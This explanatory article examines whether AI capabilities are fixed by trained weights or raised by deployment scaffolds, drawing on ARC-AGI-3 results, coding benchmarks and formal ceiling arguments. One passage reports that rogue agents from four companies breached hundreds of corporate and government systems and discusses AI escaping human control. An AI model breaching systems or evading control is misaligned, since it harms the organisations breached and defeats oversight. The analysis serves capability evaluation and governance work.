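# Whether dangerous AI capabilities are fixed in training or unlocked by deployment scaffolding

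## What is a model, and what is added to it when it is deployed?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text, such as answers, essays and computer code. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. Almost everyone uses a model through a product, in which other software writes part of the model's input, runs commands for it and stores its notes. Engineers call this software a scaffold or harness. Some of what these products can do is dangerous, such as breaking into computers, and researchers disagree about whether the developer determines these capabilities when training the weights or whether they depend on what people later build around them.

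OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize makes the test, which consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. For the two scaffolds, ARC Prize kept the weights and the games the same and changed the memory. With its Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but a large gap remains when the settings match. At the highest setting the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, and at the lowest, "none", they are 35.2% and 96.7%.

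OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The test's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

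ARC Prize uses one score to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. Many reports mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored with the Standard scaffold. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology site TNW, corrected the site's own coverage on this point and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison.

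*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) contains a similar rule for testers. They should run a model in several scaffolds if they want to judge the model itself, but can count the scaffold as part of what they measure if they want to judge a finished product. The choice of scaffold barely affects how models rank on some tests and reorders them on others. Agreement between scaffolds about which models are best ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, where a higher number means closer agreement. Assessing the risk of misuse requires a different measure, the best result an attacker could get out of the weights with any reasonable scaffold. This is the model's latent capability, while its effective capability is the result with one particular scaffold and budget.

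### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts text, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

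The next stage is post-training. Developers train the model on chosen examples of good work, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and the training process rewards successful attempts. The reward can come from a human rater or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

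A model's weights stop changing when the developer settles on a version to release. Using the model after that, which is called inference, reads the weights without changing them. If a chatbot recalls on Friday what its user told it on Monday, other software has saved the text and put it back into the model's input. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that today's models are largely static because a network that goes on learning new tasks tends to lose its skill at old ones. This could change, as researchers are working on continual learning, which would let the weights develop during use.

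Developers continue to fine-tune their models after launch, but each round produces a new set of weights. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests to those servers. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, so others can train it further after the developer has finished.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists system integration as a step between training a model and releasing it to the public. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, links to other applications and software that processes content. Developers add some parts to make the product more capable and others, such as filters that block harmful requests, to make it safer.

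### What people can still add

The simplest addition is a prompt, the text given to the model as input. For example, a shop can turn a general model into a help desk by starting every conversation with its refund policy and an instruction to be brief.

A language model by itself can only write text, so it needs other software to use tools. The developer gives it a format for requesting, say, tomorrow's weather forecast. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software looks up the forecast and adds it to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Web searches and computer commands work the same way.

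The scaffolds that matter most for dangerous tasks let a model use tools in a loop. A model that pursues a goal through such a loop is called an agent. *What is an AI agent harness?*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the example of a request to fix an application's faulty login. A model that answers once can suggest a likely fix, while a coding agent reads the project's files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The model proposes each step, and the scaffold carries it out, keeps the record, feeds back the result and determines when the loop stops.

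Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input while it works. For example, an AI office assistant might look up the relevant page of the staff handbook before answering a question about parental leave. The model does not need to have been trained on the handbook, and it retains nothing from it afterwards.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it is the only addition described here that changes the weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. The dataset can also be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of stronger models. Because the weights change, an experiment that includes fine-tuning cannot show what a scaffold does for a fixed model.

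Run-time compute is the computing done while a model is in use. It can be used to let the model reason at length before it answers, or to generate many answers and pick the best. The same report illustrates the first use with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system that replies at once says a sugar cube, while one that reasons first considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settles on a coffee bean. The effects of training and run-time compute are hard to separate because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, extra run-time compute did little for earlier models, and reinforcement learning made later ones able to benefit from it.

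Finally, several agents can share a job, with one drafting a report, for instance, and another checking its figures. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists a larger case from 2026, in which a researcher named Carlini set a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and then mostly left them to work on their own.

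Goemans and colleagues call improvements of this kind "non-model gains". They include one that no developer can test in advance, in which a government might connect a model to classified data, such as a private stock of undisclosed software flaws.

### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Companies and government institutes test models for a short list of dangerous capabilities. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that their concern is mainly biological, chemical and cyber risk. His group counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. It took these thresholds from the definitions of critical incidents and risks in some frontier AI laws.

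Cyber risk covers two skills. Vulnerability discovery is finding a security flaw in software, and exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working attack, for example by finding an input that corrupts a program's memory so precisely that the attacker can run any code. An attacker needs both, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in its analysis of Anthropic's Mythos models.

In biology and chemistry, the worry is that a model might give a novice the help an expert would, such as details about pathogens or laboratory instructions good enough to follow. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out.

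The remaining item is long autonomous action, where the scaffold's role is clearest because a model without a loop stops after one reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control for good. By October 2026, the Harvard Gazette was reporting that rogue agents from four companies had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. A breach falls far short of permanent loss of control, but it requires an agent that can act at length without supervision.

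Goemans and colleagues give two reasons why attention nonetheless focused on training. First, performance rose so regularly with the computing and data used in pretraining that researchers could fit curves to it. Second, frontier training was so expensive that only a few companies could do it, which gave regulators a short list of organisations to watch and a natural time to ask for tests, just before release. The companies' own safety policies and much recent legislation follow that pattern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and run-time compute.

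### Two positions

The strongest form of the first position is that training lays down everything a model will ever be able to do, and later additions only bring it out. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, defends a version of it in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, arguing that post-training extracts and amplifies behaviours the base model already has. His best evidence comes from mathematics, which developers once tried to teach models with millions of worked examples. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now takes models much further. Since that method rewards what the model already sometimes does, Lambert infers that the ability was already there. He grants that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to tell whether a skill is new.

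Lambert was writing about post-training, which changes the weights. His argument should apply more strongly to a scaffold, which cannot change them. Evidence from hacking gives it some support. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the exploit development of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" over earlier models, and cite it as a main reason why Anthropic, their employer, held back a general release. The training view predicts that jumps like this will come with new weights.

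On the opposing view, weights alone do nothing, and a capability belongs to the assembled system. Alex Zhang takes this view furthest in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*. He argues that a language model is a function from text to text, and that nothing in this definition requires the function to be a single neural network. He has proposed recursive language models, in which a network can call itself repeatedly from inside a programming environment to work through inputs of almost any length, and he counts the whole arrangement as the language model. Some writers on governance already use "capability" this way. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses the word to mean the actions that a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has.

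Zhang's point is partly about definitions, but it matters for safety because additions are cheap. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that improve a model after pretraining, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarises the results. A typical technique raised scores as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. Its one-time cost was under 10% of the cost of pretraining, often under 0.1%, though some techniques also made each use of the model far more expensive. Some of the gains came from fine-tuning, so the survey does not measure the effect of scaffolds alone. Still, if people outside the developer can improve a model that much, one that was safe at release may not stay safe. The security company AISLE makes a related claim about bug-finding, that the system matters more than the model.

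Most researchers take a position between these two views. Goemans and colleagues argue for looking beyond the model, but they concede that the best-known successes of scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, and they want system-level rules alongside model-level ones. They also suggest that better base models multiply what an elaborate scaffold can add, so the jump that Cheng and colleagues saw could come from both the model and the scaffold.

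Scores on programming tests also depend on both the model and the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that one scaffold scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. Two rival scaffolds scored nearly the same with Claude Opus 4.5, at 76.8% and 77.6%. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on a harder test, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another.

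How much a scaffold adds also depends on the model inside it. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed between 69.8% and 92.3% of tasks on the first attempt across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1's scores stayed within one percentage point. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did, and that a scaffold could help one model and hold another back.

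## What would it mean for a capability to be fixed in training?

Running a model on a set of tasks requires choosing the weights W, the scaffold S and the run-time compute budget B. The budget can be a limit on time, money or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Effective capability, E(W, S, B), is the average score that one such combination gets on the tasks. A model's output is partly random, so the average must cover repeated runs as well as different tasks.

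Latent capability is the highest effective capability that the same weights can reach with any scaffold in a stated class, within a stated budget:

L(W) = the maximum of E(W, S, B) over every scaffold S in the class

The class might be every scaffold that lets the model run commands on one computer and does not call another model. Nobody can try all of them, so a test result only shows that latent capability is at least that high. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gave models larger token budgets inside a single simple scaffold, describes its results as a conservative lower bound. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the higher score that better prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning would produce. Developers try to shrink this gap before they release a model.

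### One model in five scaffolds

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five scaffolds that differed in their prompts, workflows and tools. All five ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which an agent repairs faults reported in real software projects and automatic tests check each repair.

The model solved 147 issues (49%) with the best scaffold and between 102 and 119 with each of the other four. It solved only 52 issues with all five scaffolds, but 184 with at least one. Hao and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a limit of the model in one scaffold disappears in another.

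GPT-4o's latent capability on this test depends on which scaffolds the class contains. If it contains only the five, the latent capability is 147 issues, the most that any of them solves. But a larger scaffold that ran all five on every issue and submitted whichever repair worked would solve 184, given about five times the compute and a reliable way to recognise a working repair.

Some of the spread may be luck, since the comparison gives one result for each scaffold. If a model had an even chance of solving an issue on each try, then in five runs with the same scaffold it would succeed at least once 97% of the time and all five times only 3% of the time. The large difference between 184 and 52 could therefore arise even if the scaffolds were equally good. Luck is a less likely explanation for the best scaffold's lead of at least 28 issues.

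### Three claims

People who call a capability fixed in training may mean different things. The weights-only claim is that performance depends only on the weights, so E(W, S, B) would be the same for every scaffold and budget. The comparison claim is weaker: when two models perform differently, most of the difference comes from their weights. The ceiling claim is that the weights set a maximum that better scaffolds can approach but never exceed.

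GPT-4o's results and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 contradict the weights-only claim. A defender of the claim could still argue that a scaffold only does what the model could have learned to do by itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tests this argument with small networks trained from scratch. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box through a maze onto a target.

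In one experiment, researchers put a trained network inside a scaffold that searches through possible moves. They then trained a second network of the same size on records of the whole system at work, to see whether it could learn to search without the scaffold. The second network did about as well as the first network alone, and much worse than the first network with its scaffold. More records and longer training barely helped, but larger networks closed the gap.

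The same thing happened with Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, on competition mathematics. It reached 43.6% with a scaffold that called it 85 times per problem. After training on the records and answering in one pass, it levelled off near 36%, while a model with 4 billion weights caught up with the scaffold. The scaffold's advantage comes partly from the extra compute used by making 85 calls instead of one. In a separate arithmetic experiment, a network trained to write out more steps of reasoning matched the scaffold and eventually beat it. These are all small models, and the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

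### Dividing the credit between weights and scaffold

The comparison claim assumes that we can say how much of a difference comes from the weights. This is simple if the weights and the scaffold each add a fixed amount to the score, but not if the value of one depends on the other, as these invented scores show.

| Invented scores | Simple scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 20 |
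| New model | 12 | 60 |

Suppose a company moves from the old model in the simple scaffold to the new model in the better one, and its score rises from 10 to 60. If it changes the model first, the new weights add 2 points and the scaffold adds 48. If it changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 points and the new weights add 40. Both ways of dividing the gain are correct, and the scores give no reason to prefer either order.

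The new model alone adds 2 points and the better scaffold alone adds 10. The other 38 points appear only when the company has both, and statisticians call them an interaction. If the last score in the table were 22 instead of 60, there would be no interaction and the order would not matter. Averaging the two orders gives 21 points to the weights and 29 to the scaffold. This convention is reasonable, but it splits the 38 points in half, and a different split would not be a mistake.

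The same problem comes up when researchers report shares of variance, as they usually do, meaning how much of the spread in scores goes with each factor. In the invented table, 27% of the variance goes with the model, 51% with the scaffold and 22% with the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a controlled test of medical AI agents, counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share, which would give the scaffold 73% here. Counting it as part of the model's share would give the model 49%. If both shares included the interaction, they would add up to more than 100%.

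Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Within each comparison, they changed only the scaffold, keeping the time limit and model-serving software the same. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. This figure includes the whole interaction as part of the scaffold's share, so it supports the comparison claim for these models, although no scaffold was best for all of them.

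Programming tests can make the scaffold look even less important. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. Both numbers are small because most of the variance came from other sources, such as task difficulty, which explained 32%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

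*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers many benchmarks and also found that the model mattered more than the scaffold. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. But the statistical method behind this figure assigns each model and each scaffold a fixed number of points, which assumes that models and scaffolds don't interact. Applied to the invented table, it would miss all 38 points.

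Other results go the opposite way. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Each model lost 34 points when the scaffold changed, which is more than the 22-point difference between the models. That difference was the same in both scaffolds, so the two models' ranking stayed the same. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, so its position relative to the other two changed.

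The disagreement probably comes largely from the testers' choice of scaffolds. Three capable, general-purpose coding scaffolds will give similar results, while a specialised scaffold can do far better than a generic one. The choice of models also matters, since the weights would account for nearly all of the variance if a test included a model from 2020. The share of variance that comes from weights therefore depends on the models and scaffolds in the test.

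### What a ceiling has to leave out

The ceiling claim is about latent capability, so its meaning depends on which scaffolds are allowed. If any scaffold is allowed, the claim is empty. A scaffold that contains the answers to a test can score 100% with any model weights. A scaffold can also pass every task to a stronger model and return the reply, so the weaker model's ceiling is at least as high as the stronger model's score.

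Real scaffolds can come close to containing the answer. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that when stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, accuracy rose with the share of questions that the scaffold's own fixed code and rules answered.

Gai and colleagues prove a result that shows how much a scaffold can contribute. Their task is to determine whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The model can only look up in a table whether a direct link joins two given points. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and asks the model about links from each of them until it finds the destination or runs out of points.

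Together they solve every case, but no transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) of fixed depth and reasonable size can do so by itself, even if it writes out a short chain of reasoning first. The proof relies on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory that most experts believe. The scaffold clearly adds ability here, but the weights contribute so little that a few lines of ordinary code could replace them. It would therefore be odd to say that training set the limit on what the system can do.

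The budget needs a limit as well. A language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so it could in principle write any text if the software that picks the tokens does not discard unlikely ones. If the chance of a correct answer is one in a million, a million attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one, which a scaffold with an automatic check could then pick out. With unlimited attempts, any model would eventually solve every task that a computer can check and whose answer fits within the model's output.

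A useful ceiling claim therefore has to rule out stored answers, stronger models and unlimited compute. This is hard because even ordinary tools can contain answers. A calculator contains the answers to arithmetic questions, and a database of known software flaws contains part of an attack. Excluding the database might make sense when comparing models, but an attacker could still use it. One way to deal with this is to run the same scaffold with a much weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeds, the task does not depend on the stronger model's abilities.

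### A formal argument for a ceiling

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) sets out a ceiling argument for agents that repeatedly revise their own work. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. The quality of each draft is scored from 0 to 1, so if the first draft scores 0.6, later rounds can add at most 0.4 in total, however many there are. If every round improves the draft, the improvements must shrink towards zero, because adding at least some fixed amount each round would eventually push quality above 1.

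They then treat the agent as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is a scaffold that the agent can rewrite, and they make two assumptions:

- Rewriting C can bring new edits within the agent's reach while W stays the same. For example, an agent that cannot tell whether its repairs work, because a test fails at random, might write a small script that runs the test in isolation. In later rounds it can check repairs that it could not check before.
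- There is a maximum quality V\*(W) that no draft can exceed, with any scaffold the model can construct.

It follows that the agent's quality levels off at or below V\*(W), and that getting past this maximum requires a change to the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that freezing the weights guarantees an eventual limit but does not guarantee steady behaviour before the agent reaches it, because each improvement to the scaffold could bring another jump.

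The mathematics is simple, and they checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, the ceiling claim. They acknowledge that neither assumption is a theorem and that nobody has measured either one. Every score out of 1 has a maximum, so a ceiling means little unless V\*(W) falls short of what a dangerous task requires. The assumption also covers only scaffolds that the model can construct, so the same weights might do more in a scaffold built by a team of engineers or by a stronger model.

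The paper also shows that picking the best answer from several agents cannot exceed the highest quality that any one of them can reach on a task. It can still increase the number of tasks solved. The best scaffold for GPT-4o solved 147 issues, and picking the working repair from all five scaffolds would have solved 184, because different ones solved different issues.

The argument has an exception for scaffolds that can change the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. Such a scaffold can raise V\*(W), so the ceiling no longer holds. SEAL has a different limit, because its performance on earlier tasks fell as updates accumulated. The exception also covers test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it is in use.

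Their own data are consistent with a ceiling but do not establish one. They gave Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. The average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.029 for Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.033 for Haiku. However, the average included issues the agent had already solved, which could not improve further, and the unsolved issues were harder. They also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, where the amount of code changed tended to fall from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. Human programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools existed, so it may be a general feature of how code is edited.

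They propose, but have not run, an experiment that would settle more. It would give one fixed model four scaffolds in turn. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search the code, and the fourth can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Every scaffold would get the same tasks and run for every round, even after a success. They would mainly measure how many tasks the model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. If this number stayed the same across all four scaffolds, their hypothesis that a scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do would be wrong, at least for these tools. If it rose, the model's weights would allow more than the scaffold without tools had shown.

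## How much can performance rise while the weights stay the same?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would give a frozen model additional tools one at a time. Most existing measurements are cruder because they compare a model's performance in a plain scaffold and an elaborate one, which usually differ in several ways at once.

### Why a scaffold helps

A language model takes in one piece of text and returns another. A 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, written with Epoch AI, lists tasks that this format handles poorly, such as those with several parts, those that need trial and error, and long ones that depend on storing and retrieving information. A scaffold gets around the problem by calling the model many times and controlling what text it receives each time.

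The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to save whatever will matter later. AutoGPT, an early agent scaffold, prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, save the list and carry them out, which kept the model working on the original goal. Voyager, a scaffold for the game Minecraft, saved the model's working programs for simple actions in a library. Later programs for complicated actions could call them, so the agent got better with practice although nobody retrained the model.

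Splitting a task into parts helps because small parts are easier to get right. Parsel, a scaffold for programming problems, has a model describe a program as a set of small functions and write several versions of each. It then tests combinations of these versions against the requirements. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems on one benchmark, while two earlier systems each solved at most 14.5%.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program needs five functions and each draft of a function has a one in ten chance of being correct. A single draft of the whole program is then correct one time in 100,000. With ten separate drafts of each function, there is about a 12% chance that every function has at least one correct version, and automatic tests can find the combination that works.

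Running code lets a model calculate answers it would otherwise have to guess. When a model multiplies two long numbers without code, it predicts plausible digits, while a program computes them. ARC Prize (2026) gave the top award in its first prize round for ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, a scaffold by Tufa Labs in which a small open-source model plays each game by writing and running Python code.

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let it execute code, and the model built its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the board. ARC Prize counts such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who took the test had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

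A scaffold can also check results and use them in the next attempt. Reflexion, another scaffold from 2023, showed GPT-4 its previous attempt and the result, asked how it could have done better, and put the answer into the next prompt. Tree of Thoughts checks partial solutions. In one of its tasks, the model must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, using basic arithmetic. A model that answers in one pass may commit to a bad first step. The scaffold has the model propose several first steps and rate them, then pursues the promising ones until it reaches an answer such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

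How much a check helps depends on its source. A failed test gives the model new information, whereas a model that rates its own steps can repeat its mistakes.

On long tasks, an agent can also get stuck trying variations of a failing approach. NVIDIA's agent system, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), includes a supervisor that watches the whole run for stalled or repetitive work and redirects the main agent to another strategy. In one seven-day run, AVO explored more than 500 ways of speeding up a program for NVIDIA's chips and kept 40 versions. Starace (2026) found in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often on harder questions, and that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points.

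All this activity produces text, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. When the record of a task outgrows the window, the scaffold can either delete the oldest part, which loses what the model learned early on, or summarise the record, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI says models perform slightly worse when the window is nearly full. In its July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, compaction and retained reasoning also cut the text the model wrote to about a sixth.

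### A common unit for improvements

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Ten more points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten more points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues proposed to convert every improvement into the extra pretraining compute that would have produced it, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score, p.
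2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p\*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, leads the model to write out its reasoning step by step. On two sets of maths problems, it improved the 62-billion-weight version of Google's PaLM model more than enlarging the model to 540 billion weights did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about nine times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 9.

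According to Epoch AI's summary, some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. Its survey covers five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a web browser, and prompting enhancements change the text it receives. "Scaffolding" covers only programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. Solution choice means generating several answers and picking one, and data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning. The table gives examples, with the one-time cost as a share of pretraining compute and the cost per use as a multiple of the model's original running cost.

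| Technique | Type | Are the weights changed? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | No | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | No | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | No | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
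| Toolformer, a model taught to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Tool use | Yes | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A checker that rates 100 answers and picks the best | Solution choice | Yes, to train the checker | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | Data | Yes | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

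Of the techniques in the survey with an estimated gain, only the first three in the table leave the weights unchanged. They have no upfront cost, but each use takes 5 to 80 times as much computing. That increase would matter to a company serving millions of customers but not to someone who needs one task done once, because even the higher bill is tiny compared with the cost of pretraining.

The compute-equivalent gain is a rough unit, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. A gain of 5 on one test does not make the model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute, because more pretraining helps with most tasks, while a calculator helps with arithmetic. The gain from a single enhancement also varies widely between tests. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on some tests, but it did not improve significantly at translation, even though it could call a translator.

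Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments themselves and took their figures from results in other papers. Many are lower bounds, calculated from cases in which a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. The size of such a bound depends on which models people happened to have trained. For example, the 26 in the table's first row is the ratio of the number of weights in two GPT-3 models, one with 175 billion and the other with 6.7 billion. For LATS on a question-answering test, they estimated a gain of about 400, but they had only two data points and called the estimate very uncertain.

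Another difficulty is that the unit depends on how quickly a test score rises with training compute. Suppose an enhancement adds 10 points. If each doubling of training compute adds 5 points, matching the enhancement takes two doublings, so the gain is 4. If each doubling adds only 1 point, matching it takes ten doublings, so the gain is 1,024. This probably explains part of the survey's largest figure, a gain of over 3,900 from training a model to follow instructions, because extra pretraining does little to improve that skill.

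The unit does not apply when a model cannot do the task at all without the scaffold. No amount of pretraining lets a bare language model move a character around Minecraft or operate a laboratory robot, so there is no C′ to estimate. The survey therefore gives no figure for several of its scaffolds, including some of the most interesting ones.

It is also unclear how well the estimates apply to later models. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from it when they repeated their calculation with newer models. They did not know how much several enhancements would add together, or how the gains would change as training runs grew. Later studies have mostly dropped the unit and compared scores directly.

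### One coding model at two levels of effort

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the software-repair benchmark. All the models ran in the same simple scaffold, with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Each run could use at most 50 messages and two million tokens. If the message history grew too long, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions.

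With a simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems. The best public result known to use the same model was 62.2%, so testing with only the simple scaffold would have missed nearly half of what its weights could do.

The 62.2% comes from a public leaderboard, not from a run by Pimpale and colleagues, so this is not a controlled experiment. They explain that the best scaffolds typically give a model more freedom to act or more run-time compute, so the budget changed along with the scaffold. These scaffolds also often contain knowledge about the test, such as separate prompts for locating the bug, writing test cases and trying again. Any programmer would give that advice, so it is hardly a stored answer, but it means that some of the 29 points came from people who had studied this kind of problem.

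Pimpale and colleagues used the difference to make two forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026. They predicted how highly users would rate the models of that date in head-to-head comparisons, then estimated the benchmark score that would correspond to that rating. They forecast 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best available scaffolds. The data behind the second forecast are less consistent, because almost every point comes from a different scaffold, but that forecast is closer to what people with an incentive to succeed would achieve.

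### Two readings of the ARC-AGI-3 gap

Astra's scores of 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter come from a better-controlled experiment. ARC Prize tested the same weights on the same private games in both scaffolds, at six levels of reasoning effort. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run instead of averaging several, so the small differences between the Adapter's six scores, which range from 96.7% to 99.9%, mean little. The gap between the scaffolds is at least 35 points at every effort level.

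The Adapter gives the model memory through retained reasoning and compaction, while the Standard scaffold leaves it with only its own notes. ARC Prize does not mention game hints or code execution in either scaffold, and its policy is to leave such tools off unless it declares them.

A better memory matters a great deal on this test because ARC Prize scores a model by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number a typical person needs. A model that forgets what a button does has to press it again, which lowers its score. With the Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

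Extra computing does not explain the gap. At the highest reasoning setting, the Standard runs cost $26,098 and the Adapter runs cost $17,332. Where both scaffolds solved a game at the same setting, the Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total. The result is unusual because the better scaffold in Pimpale's comparison may have used more computing, and LATS used about 80 times more.

On one reading, 99.9% is the model's own ability and the Standard scaffold was limiting its performance. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% as the model's score. After its July experiment with Sol, OpenAI had already argued that much of Sol's apparent confusion came from the scaffold. OpenAI's models learn during training to think in private messages that remain part of the conversation, and its products also keep those messages. A test that discards them puts the model in a situation it was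 not trained for. Human testers remembered their own thoughts between moves.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out scaffolds built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. Retained reasoning and compaction meet those conditions.

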